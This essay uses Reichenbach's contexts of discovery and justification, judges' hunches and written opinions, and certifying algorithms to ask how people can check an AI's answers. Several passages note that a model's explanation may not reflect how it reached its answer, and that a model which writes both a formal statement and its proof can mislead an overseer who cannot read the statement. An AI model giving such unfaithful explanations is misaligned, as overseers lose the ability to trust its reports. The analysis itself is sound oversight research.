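# How an AI reached its conclusion and how the conclusion is defended: discovery and justification in checking AI judgments

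## Discovery and justification, and why the distinction matters for checking AI

Philosophers of science distinguish between how a conclusion was reached and how it is defended. The context of discovery is the actual process, psychological or computational, that produced the conclusion. The context of justification is its defence by reasons or tests, which is judged by whether they support the conclusion. *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* (Aufrecht, 2018) uses the example of the theory of relativity, where the details of Einstein's life belong to discovery and the arguments and evidence for the theory belong to justification. Philosophers drew this distinction mainly to settle what their own subject should study, but it also matters now that people have to accept or reject judgments from AI systems whose workings they cannot follow.

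Suppose an archivist asks a language model who wrote an unsigned letter from the 1840s. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights adjusted by training on text until the network predicts text well. The model names a minor novelist of the period, and the answer looks right. It reached the answer by learned pattern recognition, in which a great many small regularities of style affect the result at once, so nobody can split the judgment into steps and check them one by one. The model may also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning set down before the answer, but this text need not match the computation that produced the answer. The archivist is the overseer, meaning the person, group or weaker model that must accept, reject or reward an AI's output, and this work is called oversight. She has read far less of the novelist's work than the model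 was trained on, and she has to decide whether to enter the name in the catalogue.

### Where the distinction comes from

The English names for the two contexts come from the logical empiricist Hans Reichenbach. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he used them to distinguish how a mathematician finds a theorem from how he presents it to others. He argued that real thinking is vague and skips steps that a complete argument would need, so no theory of knowledge could be both logically complete and an accurate description of how people think. He left that description to psychology.

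*Freedom in a Scientific Society* (Richardson 2006) points out that the idea itself is older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, William Whewell distinguished in 1840 between having a "happy thought", binding facts together under it, and verifying the result. He believed nobody could give rules for happy thoughts, but he did not think they were wild guesses. He thought they came to a prepared mind, and he compared the triggering fact to a spark that discharges a loaded gun. Karl Popper took a harder line in 1934. He argued that how a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but is "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge", which deals only with how the idea stands up to tests.

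### Three readings that people run together

On one reading, discovery and justification are successive stages, in which somebody has an idea and afterwards somebody defends it. This reading is hard to maintain, because one can ask about validity at every point in an idea's development, as Schiemann (2003) observes in *Criticizing a Difference of Contexts*. For example, when an AI proposes a novelist in its chain of thought, compares her dates with the letter and rejects her, it is assessing an idea during discovery. The appearance of the final answer therefore doesn't separate discovery from justification.

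Another reading treats discovery and justification as two questions rather than two stages in time. Sturm and Gigerenzer, whom Aufrecht quotes, phrase them as "How did someone come to accept that p?" and "Is p justified?" The archivist can ask both about the AI's answer at the same time, but answering one does not by itself answer the other.

Paul Hoyningen-Huene, who catalogued the versions of the distinction, proposed a more general core: the difference between describing facts and evaluating claims by epistemic norms such as truth or plausibility. He knew of nobody in the long dispute who had attacked this core. The descriptive side covers slightly more than how someone came to believe something, because it also includes what people claim. "The model cited the writer's habit of spelling 'show' as 'shew'" is a description. It doesn't settle whether the spelling is good evidence (plenty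 of people in the 1840s spelled it that way) or whether it influenced the model's answer at all. An overseer therefore can't conclude that the reasons are good, or that they produced the answer, just because the model gave them.

Aufrecht doubts that even this lean version captures what Reichenbach meant. She reads his context of justification as mostly a kind of description, with evaluation coming later under another heading.

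### Rational reconstruction

Reichenbach wanted philosophers to examine a "logical substitute" for the thinker's actual process, rather than the process itself or whatever defence of the conclusion one could devise. He called this substitute a rational reconstruction, borrowing the term from Rudolf Carnap. To build one, a philosopher keeps the start and end points of the thinking but replaces the real links between them with justifiable operations. She supplies premises that the thinker left unspoken and removes the detours. Aufrecht imagines that a reconstruction of general relativity would state the evidence logically and leave out the seven years Einstein needed to free himself from older notions of space and time.

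Reichenbach's "postulate of correspondence" requires the philosopher's reconstruction to correspond to the original thinking. The thinker should be able to recognize in it what he meant all along. If his thinking contained an inference that nobody could justify, the reconstruction has to keep it so that critics can find it. Only after reconstructing the argument does the philosopher begin the "critical task" of judging whether it holds.

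Scholars disagree about how much this ordering matters. García and Ilcic (2025), in *The good old discovery-justification distinction*, think it does not weaken Reichenbach's link between justification and reconstruction, while Schiemann finds Reichenbach's usage ambiguous. The requirement to preserve errors is the useful part here, and it sets Reichenbach apart from others who used the same term. Carnap's reconstructions contain only valid logical relations. In 1970, Imre Lakatos let historians replace what a scientist actually thought with what the scientist would have thought by following a good methodology.

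Many of the explanations that AI models give are reconstructions in this sense, or are presented as such. Asked why it named the novelist, the model may write that the letter mentions a village near her home, shares a turn of phrase with her second book and spells certain words her way. This answer is presented as a tidy version of how the model reached its conclusion, not as a log of the computation. The model isn't offering a free-standing case for her authorship either, because it was asked why it chose her.

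Suppose the network was responding to punctuation that a modern editor had imposed on both the novelist's printed works and the archive's transcript of the letter. A reconstruction that met Reichenbach's standard would cite the punctuation, and the archivist would see that the inference was worthless. One made in Lakatos's manner would cite the village and the turn of phrase instead. She cannot tell from the text alone which kind she is reading. Reichenbach could appeal to whether the thinker recognized the reconstruction as their own reasoning, though that may be weak evidence. If the archivist asks the model to confirm its account, she gets more output from the same source, so she needs other evidence that the account matches the process.

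### What the critics attacked

Much of the criticism was aimed at a claim that accompanied the distinction, that discovery is a leap that cannot be analysed rationally. In *Inductive Justification and Discovery*, Schiemann (2006) shows that Reichenbach himself suggested in 1938 that scientists' discoveries largely follow the rule of induction, though myth obscures this, and that he later gave up trying to give a rational account of them.

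Norwood Russell Hanson argued around 1960 that discovery has a logic of its own, which he called abduction. Someone meets surprising phenomena, sees that they would not be surprising if a hypothesis of type H were true, and concludes that there is good reason to work out a hypothesis of that type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists objections to this account. Historians now reject Hanson's account of his main example, Kepler's discovery that the orbit of Mars is an ellipse. The schema is also too permissive, because several hypotheses will usually explain the same phenomena. And it doesn't explain how someone conceives H, because it assumes they have already thought of it.

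That last objection seems decisive against abduction as a logic of having ideas, but it doesn't rule out abduction as a reason to investigate an idea further. Hanson concluded only that H deserves further work, not that H is true. Some philosophers therefore place another aspect of inquiry, pursuit, between generating an idea and assessing it. The archivist could likewise pursue the model's answer by spending a day in the novelist's diaries, while still leaving the catalogue entry blank.

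Early work in artificial intelligence gave another reason to doubt that discovery must be a mystery. Around 1980, a program called BACON recovered Kepler's third law by searching data with explicit rules, such as checking whether one set of values varied linearly with another. Anyone could read the rules and follow the search, although people had to choose the data and the form of law to look for. So whether a discovery breaks up into steps depends on what made it. The judgment about the letter does not break up into steps as BACON's discoveries do, and in this respect it is closer to Whewell's happy thought.

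Thomas Kuhn raised a more fundamental objection in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), using the discovery of oxygen to show how poorly the history fits a picture of discovery and justification as separate stages. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the history. Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley each obtained the gas, but Scheele's work stayed unpublished until after 1777, and Priestley did not realize that he had a new kind of gas. Antoine Lavoisier presented the oxygen theory of combustion in 1777, but he thought oxygen was a "principle of acidity", not a chemical element. Kuhn counted all of this as part of the discovery and refused to single out any one act.

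Kuhn also complained that philosophers treated the distinction as a neutral starting point when it was part of a theory about science. García and Ilcic, following Hoyningen-Huene, break that theory into three claims: innovation divides into a discovery phase and a justification phase, discovery has no structure that logic can examine, and logical analysis is enough to understand justification. Kuhn thought these claims had to be tested against the history of science, like those of any other theory.

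Defenders replied that the distinction holds even without the other claims once attached to it. *Justification, Discovery and the Naturalizing of Epistemology* (1980) defends it against direct critics and against philosophers who would merge the theory of knowledge with psychology. Kuhn may have conceded more than his reputation suggests. He wrote that we could still learn something important from such distinctions, "appropriately recast", and Aufrecht (2010) argues that he accepted the contrast between thought processes and justification as well as the one between "is" and "ought". For an overseer, the defenders' reply looks right, because the archivist can give up all three claims Kuhn attacked and still need separate answers about how the model arrived at the name and whether the name is correct.

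### When origin is evidence

Keeping the two questions apart guards against the genetic fallacy, which is accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. In Reichenbach's time, opponents of relativity dismissed it as "Jewish science". Aufrecht, drawing on the historian of philosophy Don Howard, notes that one can read Reichenbach's distinction as a defence against that charge, since it separates the evaluation of a theory from the person who proposed it. Rejecting or trusting the model's answer merely because a machine produced it would be the same mistake.

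Yet Schiemann points out that the distinction does not forbid anyone to use facts about origin in answering a question about validity. A source that has usually been right about similar matters gives some reason to believe what it reports next. Bayes' theorem shows how much. Let H be the claim that the novelist wrote the letter, and A the event that the model names her. Then

odds of H given A = prior odds of H × P(A if H is true) / P(A if H is false).

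If, in trials on letters of known authorship, the model names her for 80 per cent of the letters she wrote and 2 per cent of those by other people, the fraction on the right is 40. If the archivist had put the odds that she wrote this letter at 1 to 20 before asking, they are now 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67 per cent. This inference from origin isn't fallacious, because the model is more likely to name her when she wrote the letter than when she didn't. Judging a physicist's theory by his ancestry is fallacious because his ancestry is no more likely when the theory is true than when it is false, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

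The calculation depends on this letter being similar to the trial letters. If those all came from edited volumes and this one is a raw transcript, the 80 and the 2 may not apply to it. The model's record also matters less as direct evidence comes in, and it would hardly matter if the archivist found the novelist's own dated draft of the letter.

### What an overseer can ask for

The archivist can ask for a *process explanation*, an account of what actually caused the output. It would reveal the influence of the editor's punctuation. But an accurate account need not include any reason to believe the answer. For example, she could learn nothing about who wrote the letter from a complete record of the network's arithmetic.

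The archivist can instead ask for an *independent justification*, meaning reasons whose strength she can judge without knowing how the model reached its conclusion. The village, the dates and the handwriting are reasons of this kind. So are the legal grounds in an opinion that a judge writes after deciding by hunch, and the certificate that some computer programs attach to an answer so that a simple checker can confirm it. Some writers on opaque AI models hold that an overseer needs nothing more. But the archivist must be able to assess the reasons herself, and she will be able to do so less often the further the model's abilities exceed hers.

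She needs less knowledge to use *track-record evidence*, meaning grounds for trusting an output because its source has been right often enough on similar cases. She doesn't have to understand the network or the novelist's style, as long as someone has tested the model on letters whose writers are known. The test results give her a probability that the model is right about this letter, but she can't tell from them whether this is one of the letters it gets wrong.

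The model's own paragraph about the village and the turn of phrase could serve as a process explanation or an independent justification, and the archivist has to check it differently in each case. As a process explanation, it is useful only if those features really influenced the network's conclusion. But it can be entirely false about the network and still be a sound independent justification, which she would need a map and a copy of the second book to check.

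## Judges' hunches and written opinions

Lawyers have argued for about a century over how the reasons judges publish relate to how they decide cases. In *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929), Joseph C. Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, described his own method. He settled plain cases more or less by rule of thumb. In difficult cases, he read the record, the briefs and the authorities several times, thought about them, and waited for the hunch, an "intuitive flash of understanding" that connected the question to a decision. He wrote the opinion after the hunch came.

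Hutcheson distinguished a judge's decision from the "apologia" for it, his term for the opinion in which the judge explains or excuses that decision. He also called the opinion a rationalization, meaning reasons that someone composes to support a conclusion he has already reached in some other way, though those reasons may still be good.

Hutcheson's best example is a patent case. One side claimed that a device showed invention of the highest order, and the other that it was a mere mechanical advance. Hutcheson announced that he would study the papers and then "hunch it out". He expected that a flash of invention in the device would produce an answering flash in his mind. When the hunch came, he found that the patent was valid and that the defendant had infringed it, and he then "bewordled" his opinion in support. One lawyer, who believed in hunches, was satisfied because he thought this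 one was correct, while the other, who had no patience with hunches, was persuaded by the legal argument. Both accepted the result, so no higher court reviewed it, and their satisfaction is weak evidence that the device was an invention.

Hutcheson's hunches were more than guesses, because he partly tested them before he wrote his opinion. In cases about collisions at sea, where each crew swore that its own ship was not at fault, he replayed the accident in his head, placing each witness where that witness claimed to have stood. When a hunch came, he rearranged the scene to match it and checked whether the story was now consistent. According to *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025), Hutcheson explained in 1961 that he had never meant to free judges from precedent. His contemporary Jerome Frank also thought readers should not take Hutcheson too literally, because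 legal rules help a judge check his hunches and suggest some of them.

### The opinion as a test of the decision

If Hutcheson was right, many opinions set out a chain of legal reasoning that the judge never followed. In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom applied the distinction between discovery and justification to the courts and argued that this is not a defect. Oldfather (2008) sets out the argument in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*. A judge might hit on the right result while looking at a sunset. An opinion that described the sunset would be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether the decision was lawful. The purpose of an opinion is to show that existing law supports the decision, so leaving out how the judge got there is not a fault.

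Wasserstrom thought that how a court discovers its conclusions matters in the long run, because the court has reason to adopt whichever procedure leads to more conclusions it can justify. Relying on hunches would then require evidence of their track record, such as a count of how often judges were able to justify their first hunches, but Hutcheson offered only his own experience.

Martin Golding later compared a judge's written opinion to a scientific experiment. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed before a fire, but chemists still had to find out whether benzene has that structure. Golding thought it unfortunate if a judge did not believe the reasons he gave, but held that this did not affect whether the reasons were adequate.

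Two cases in Wright (2006), *The Role of Intuition in Judicial Decisionmaking*, support separating how a conclusion is reached from how it is defended. In 1964 Justice Potter Stewart declined to define hard-core pornography, wrote "I know it when I see it", and added that the film before the court didn't qualify. This may be a candid process explanation, but a reader who disagrees can't check anything in it. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that an experienced police officer's hunch can't supply the reasonable suspicion he needs to stop someone, even if the hunch turns out to be right. The officer may start from a hunch, but he needs objective facts that others can assess.

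The weak point in Wasserstrom's reply is that the test can miss many incorrect results. As Oldfather notes, two lines of precedent often point to opposite results, so a competent judge could write a respectable opinion for either side. Suppose that where the law is settled, a judge can write an acceptable opinion for 95 per cent of correct results and 5 per cent of incorrect ones. A reader who began at even odds and learned that an acceptable opinion exists would then be 95 per cent confident in the result, by the formula that the archivist used for the model's track record. If the figures in close cases are 90 and 80, her confidence would rise only to about 53 per cent. These figures are invented, but an acceptable opinion is weak evidence whenever judges could write one almost as often for incorrect results as for correct ones. The opinion is therefore least informative in close cases,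 which were the cases in which Hutcheson waited for a hunch.

A reader can weigh an opinion's argument against the losing side's brief, but she needs criteria she can apply, and Hutcheson denied that patent cases always have them. He was arguing against Roberts, a treatise writer who wanted courts to decide patentability by objective evidence alone. If Hutcheson was right, an opinion in such a case can't be a full independent justification, because it leaves out whatever settles the matter. On Roberts's view, the opinion could be complete and the judge wouldn't need the hunch.

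Oldfather also objects that Wasserstrom and Golding treated a court's decision as the choice of a winner. A defendant wins whether the court rules that he was not negligent or that the plaintiff's own negligence bars the claim, but future litigants learn different things from the two rulings. For everyone except the parties, the stated ground is most of what the court has decided. Readers also use opinions to predict what the court will do next. If judges regularly respond to something they leave out of their opinions, a lower court can follow the published rule exactly and still be reversed.

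### Whether writing the reasons changes the result

Many judges report that writing an opinion tests the decision it defends. They say "it won't write" of a result that seemed right until someone tried to draft the opinion. Judge Alvin Rubin described a court that reads the briefs, studies the record, votes, and then finds it cannot justify the vote in acceptable professional form. Judge Richard Posner remarked that reasoning that seems sound in the head can look half-baked on paper. If this happens often, writing the opinion is part of how judges reach a decision as well as how they defend it.

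These are judges' recollections of their own work, and nobody has counted how often a failed draft changes a vote. Writing might also make some judgments worse. Oldfather reviews experiments in which people who talked aloud did better at a puzzle that calls for step-by-step logic, but people who described faces in words became worse at recognizing them. The psychologist Jonathan Schooler called the second effect verbal overshadowing, in which people attend to features they can name and neglect the rest. Oldfather infers that having to write an opinion could harm decisions that depend on many facts that are hard to put into words. But Berger (2013), in *A Revised View of the Judicial Hunch*, argues that intuition misleads judges when they assess people or predict the future, and helps them solve legal problems. A hunch that a witness is honest is hard to put into words, and on Berger's view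 it is also the kind that most needs checking. Hutcheson agreed at least that demeanour is a poor guide, because in his experience the smartest liars often made the most plausible witnesses.

Experiments with Chinese judges give the best evidence that writing out reasons can constrain a judge's decision. In *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, Liu (2016) asked judges to decide a case about a poor man who injured a pedestrian while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle. The law required him to pay the victim's full loss, which was more than he could easily afford. Some judges gave their verdict before writing their reasons, and others wrote their reasons first.

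| | Reasons first | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who ordered full compensation | 24 of 37 (65%) | 14 of 44 (32%) |
| Average award | 183,490 yuan | 138,402 yuan |
| Average confidence in the decision | 56% | 69% |

Chance alone would produce a difference this large in the verdicts about three times in a thousand. The judges who wrote first followed the law more often and were less confident, which fits the idea that writing brought them into conflict with their first reaction.

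In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018), Liu tested the effect of disliking a defendant. According to an earlier version in Liu's dissertation, judges had to decide whether a killing was self-defence or manslaughter, and some read material implying that the defendant was a corrupt official, which was irrelevant to that question. Among judges who decided at once, those who had read this material were significantly harsher. The material had much less effect on judges who wrote reasons first. Liu also ran the experiment with a previous conviction, which the law does allow judges to consider, and found that writing reasons did not reduce its influence. This makes it less likely that writing merely pushed every judge towards a middling sentence.

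A forced pause before the decision, one minute long in the dissertation version, reduced the bias to a similar degree, so the writing itself may not be what helps. In the 2018 paper, handing the writing to someone else, as many American judges do with their law clerks, reinforced judges' biases. An opinion therefore seems able to restrain a decision when the person deciding has to think it through before committing to a result. Readers of the finished opinion usually can't tell whether that happened.

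### What the written reasons leave out

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn tried to find out what influences judges' decisions by varying a case and comparing the outcomes. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal modelled on a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an allied army that he knew was committing atrocities, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. According to the *Online Appendix*, both sides agreed that the general had to go free if the law required him to have directed his help specifically at the crimes, so the judges only had to decide whether the law required this.

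The experimenters varied the precedent and the defendant independently. Half the judges received a recent precedent that rejected the requirement, and half received one that stated it. The defendant was either a Serbian general who later led the political party United Serbia, or a Croatian general who later joined a reconciliation commission and whose brief expressed deep regret. Neither man's later life nor his feelings could affect what the law required.

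The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the convictions, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. Judges upheld the less sympathetic general's conviction more often than the other defendant's, and the rates differed by 45 per cent. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendants' characteristics.

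The sample was small. If 16 judges saw each defendant, a gap of that size amounts to about seven judges. In a later comparison, Spamann and Klöhn (2024), *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, found the opposite pattern among 91 law students. The students' decisions followed the law and not their sympathies, so the precedents were strong enough to sway some readers. But Klerman and Spamann (2022), *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case in a preregistered experiment and found no evidence that sympathy mattered, and at best weak evidence that the law did. It is still unclear how much sympathy influences judges in ordinary cases.

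The 2016 result doesn't refute the judges who report that they sometimes can't write an opinion justifying the decision they had reached. As Liu points out, Spamann and Klöhn collected the reasons after the verdict, when the judges in the study could no longer revise it. Those judges knew from the start that they would have to give reasons, but this wasn't enough to remove the gap between the defendants.

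In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) confirmed that factors outside the law could sway serving Chinese judges. They then showed that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify the biased results without stating the real influence. Legal skill is therefore not a safeguard by itself, because the training that helps judges notice bad arguments also helps them construct passable ones.

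Judges may also omit influences that are proper. Chinese judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most had said in surveys that precedent played at most a marginal role in their work. In an experiment by Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021), precedent nonetheless seemed to influence them significantly. They spent more time on earlier cases than on statutes, typically read the cases first, and rarely mentioned them in their reasons. Following precedent is a respectable way to decide, so the conventions of opinion writing probably explain the omission better than bias does. None of these studies can establish whether a particular judge knew what had influenced the decision, which is a question for laboratory work on self-knowledge.

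Someone reading a single opinion from the 2016 experiment could have checked every legal step while learning nothing about how the defendant influenced the decision. The experimenters found that influence only by comparing judges who had received different versions of the case. An opinion is therefore limited as an explanation of how a judge reached a decision, though a judge who disliked the Serbian general could still have been right about the law.

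### When the law asks for the actual grounds

Courts don't always give reasons for their decisions. Trial judges who rule on evidence during a hearing seldom explain why. Oldfather reports that one federal appeals court decided about 60 per cent of its cases between 1989 and 1996 by summary orders, which announced only that the lower court's judgment stood.

An American appeals court may uphold a lower court's judgment on any ground that the record supports, even if the lower court's reasons were wrong. Hutcheson knew judges with excellent judgment who explained their decisions poorly, and those decisions were "hardly ever" affirmed for the reasons the judges gave. Under this rule, much as in Wasserstrom's account of hunches, somebody must be able to justify the decision, but that person need not be the judge who made it.

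Government agencies face a different rule, which comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). A court may uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave for it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, was overseeing the reorganization of a utility company. While the Commission was considering the plans, the company's managers bought preferred shares, and the Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other holders. It said that principles already laid down by the courts forbade managers to profit in this way. The Supreme Court found that the earlier cases did not forbid it. The Commission's lawyers then argued that its long experience with reorganizations justified the order, but the Court would not consider this because the Commission had not based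 its order on that experience. The Court sent the case back. The Commission reached the same result, this time relying on its experience and the aims of the statute, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote the 1943 opinion, accepted the more lenient rule for lower courts and explained why it did not apply to the Commission. An appeals court can decide a question of law for itself, so it would be pointless to send a case back just to have the lower court enter the same judgment for a better reason. But Congress had given the Commission the job of deciding what was fair in a reorganization. If judges supplied a policy reason that the Commission had never adopted, they would be making the Commission's choice for it and guessing that it would have chosen the same way. Frankfurter noted that appeals courts also can't uphold a lower court's judgment by finding a fact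 that only a jury may find. Whether a court can uphold a decision for a new reason therefore depends on who has the authority to make the judgment that reason requires.

*Chenery* holds an agency to the grounds it gave, which may differ from what moved the officials, so it requires less than a true process explanation. In 1941 the Court had disapproved of questioning a cabinet secretary about how he had reached a decision, and courts look behind an agency's stated reasons only in unusual circumstances, such as strong signs of pretext. An official could decide by hunch, write an opinion in support and fully satisfy *Chenery*. The rule does ensure that the responsible body has considered a reason and committed itself to it, which gives officials at least some chance of discovering, as they write, that they can't justify a bad decision. A defence that lawyers think of later can't provide this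 check, because the decision has already been made.

The archivist is usually in the position of the appeals court. If the model's reasons for naming the novelist are worthless but she finds a dated draft in the novelist's hand, she can enter the name in the catalogue on that ground. She also has the authority to replace the model's judgment with her own, so the constitutional part of Frankfurter's argument doesn't apply to her. But she may lack the competence to do so. An appeals court can safely supply a new ground because its judges can decide the question themselves. If the archivist defends the model's answer with an argument from literary style, she is relying on her own judgment in the area where she consulted the model because she knew too little.

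## Certificates that can be checked without trusting their source

For some questions, the source of an answer can also supply a *certificate*, which is data that lets a simple checker confirm the answer without trusting the source. An overseer who lacks expertise can then check the answer with almost no knowledge of the subject, instead of relying on her own judgment.

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) explain in *Certifying Algorithms* how ordinary software can do this. A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y and a witness w, their name for the certificate. A separate and much simpler program, the checker, reads all three and accepts only if w proves that y is a correct output for x. They also require that a user can easily understand why a valid witness proves the answer.

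That last requirement rules out using the complete record of the program's computation as w. A checker could replay the record and confirm that it is accurate. But an accurate record shows that y is correct only if the program is correct, and whether the program is correct is what the user wanted to know. So even a perfect explanation of the process usually fails as a certificate.

### Two worked examples

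Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and supplies the numbers 4 and −5 as its witness. The user checks three pieces of arithmetic:

252 = 14 × 18

198 = 11 × 18

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 1008 − 990 = 18

The first two lines show that 18 divides both numbers. The third shows that nothing larger does, because any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18. If the program had wrongly answered 9, it could not have found a witness, because adding and subtracting multiples of 252 and 198 always gives a multiple of 18, and 9 is not one. A program would normally find 4 and −5 with an extended version of Euclid's algorithm, but the user doesn't need to know the algorithm, and the check would work just as well if somebody had guessed the numbers.

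The other example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph is two-colourable if one can colour every point red or blue so that each line has a red end and a blue end. When the answer is yes, the witness is a colouring, and the user checks the lines one at a time. When the answer is no, the witness is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. This spares the user from trying every colouring, which would be impossible for a graph with 100 points because it has more than 10³⁰ of them. For example, a loop might run from A to B, C, D, E and back to A. If A is red, B has to be blue, C red, D blue and E red, but a line joins E to A and both are red. Starting with blue fails in the same way. One such loop proves that the whole graph isn't two-colourable, however large it is.

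A theorem guarantees that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd loop. The programmer relies on this theorem, because without it the program might have a correct answer but no witness for it. The user can ignore the theorem because she relies only on the checker's *soundness*, which means that it never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a small, stated probability. The programmer is concerned with *completeness*, which means that every true claim has a witness that the checker will accept.

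### Why a software library adopted certificates

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher made certificates a design principle of LEDA, their library of graph and geometry programs, after one of its programs failed. From 1991 LEDA included a test of whether a graph is planar, meaning that one can draw it on paper without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They needed some days to find the bug. The algorithm was well known and had been proved correct, but a programmer had made a mistake in coding it. According to *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, by Neumann, Rizkallah and Schmidt, the error came to light only after years of intensive use, so the program's track record had also given users considerable evidence that it was correct.

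LEDA already produced a drawing when it found a graph planar, and Mehlhorn and Näher added a witness for when it is not. The program now picks out, inside the larger graph, one of two small patterns that nobody can draw without a crossing. In one of them, five points are all joined to each other. Their first version was much slower on large graphs than the uncertified test, and they took some time to develop one that was equally fast. Checking took much less code than finding the answer and its witness. For planarity, LEDA had 900 lines to find them and 130 to check them. For pairing up as many points as possible, it had 280 lines to find them and 26 to check them.

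### What acceptance leaves to trust

Acceptance proves that y is correct for this particular x, though the program may still have a bug that affects other inputs. Rejection proves less, because the program may have found the right answer and made a mistake only in the witness. McConnell and colleagues also point out that if somebody has sabotaged the program and its output still passes, the user has a correct answer and loses nothing by not knowing about the sabotage.

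Sometimes a witness proves a claim only under a condition that the checker doesn't test. Suppose a clerk tells the archivist that a card drawer has no entry for Smyth, and shows her that the card for Smith comes directly before the card for Snell. If the cards are in alphabetical order, this proves there is no entry for Smyth. If they aren't, a card for Smyth could be anywhere in the drawer, and she would have to go through all the cards to rule that out. Programs that search sorted lists have the same weakness.

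The checker must also test the whole claim. For a program that sorts lists, it must confirm that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input. If it checked only the order, a program that always returned 1, 2, 3 would pass. Mehlhorn, in a lecture on the theory of *Certifying Algorithms*, notes that the second property is as hard to check as sorting is to do, but usually trivial to prove from the program itself. For example, a program that only swaps items can't lose any. A sensible user would therefore rely on a certificate for the order, which she can check by looking at the output, and on a process explanation of how the program works for the contents.

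The checker must also be correct. In slides from a 2014 talk, also called *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn (2014) recalls that until 2011 he thought checkers were correct "because they are so simple". He and his colleagues then proved some of them correct using Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. They proved that the checker of pairings always halts, that it accepts exactly when its conditions hold, and that these conditions guarantee that no larger set of pairs exists.

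### Proof assistants and the meaning of a formal statement

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs in a formal language. Lean is now the one people use most often with AI models. A person or a model writes a statement and a proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. The proof is a witness for the statement, and the kernel is the checker. Users don't have to trust the rest of the software, which can help find the proof by any method.

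Formal proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, cites a 2005 estimate that a person needs about 40 working hours to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook, whereas OpenAI took 17 hours in Lean to verify its 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow. Computing time and working time aren't the same thing, but formal proofs clearly take far less time than they did. Cook points out that the same methods apply outside mathematics, for instance to prove that an automated contract imposes no more than a certain liability.

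The kernel establishes that a proof proves the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its reader takes it to mean. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose a programmer stores bank balances as natural numbers and asks a model to prove that no withdrawal can make a balance negative. The model will succeed, and the kernel will rightly accept the proof, even if the bank's software lets customers withdraw money they don't have. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem, because any conclusion can be proved from a contradiction.

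Further formal proof can't close this gap entirely, because someone has to compare the formal statement with an intention that exists only in people's heads or in ordinary language. A reader can test the statement on cases where she knows what should happen, such as a withdrawal of 5 from a balance of 3, but only if she can read the statement. If the model wrote both the statement and the proof, an overseer who can't read Lean is trusting the model about what it has proved.

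### Claims that resist certificates

A list of stops proves that a delivery driver can visit forty towns in under 1,000 kilometres. Certifying that no shorter route exists is much harder. A certificate is considered short if its length and the time needed to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. McConnell and colleagues show that requiring every certificate to be short would limit certification to problems in a class called NP ∩ coNP, where both "yes" and "no" answers have short certificates. Most computer scientists believe that the shortest-route problem lies outside this class, but nobody has proved it.

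A claim that nothing better exists can sometimes be checked. Suppose a manager has formed five pairs of workers from a list of permitted pairs, and claims that nobody could form more. If every permitted pair includes at least one of five named people, she is right, because each of the five can be in only one pair. Some pairing problems have no certificate this simple, but the mathematician Jack Edmonds found a slightly more elaborate kind that always works. Long certificates can be useful too. Researchers have certified that a particular tour of 85,900 cities is the shortest possible by dividing all possible tours into groups and showing that no group contains a shorter one.

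"This essay is fair" is hard to certify for a different reason. Nobody has a formal statement of fairness for a checker to test. A programmer could write a checker that counts the words given to each side, but acceptance would prove only that the counts are equal. The archivist's claim, "This novelist wrote the letter," is an intermediate case. It has a definite meaning, but no data the model could supply would strictly prove it, since even a dated draft in the novelist's hand might be a forgery.

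In principle, a surprisingly wide range of programs can produce certificates. McConnell and colleagues prove that every deterministic program that places no conditions on its input can produce one with little extra computation. The certificate consists of the program's text, a formal proof that the program is correct, and the record of its run. Adding the proof makes the record useful. Mehlhorn had expected the opposite result and in 2014 still felt that it ought to be true. The theorem doesn't help with a language model, though, because it assumes that there is already a formal proof that the program gives correct answers.

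Randomized algorithms pose another problem. A Monte Carlo algorithm makes random choices and, within a fixed time, gives the right answer with a probability of, say, at least 3/4. Suppose it could also supply, equally quickly, a witness that an ordinary checker could verify with certainty. One could then rerun the algorithm until a witness passed the check. This would take at most 4/3 runs on average, and the answer would always be right. But for some problems nobody knows a fast method that never errs, so nobody knows how to supply such witnesses quickly either. This is no objection to certificates from language models in general. The models usually choose their words partly at random, but a 4 and −5 generated that way still certify the 18.

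### Checks with a small chance of error

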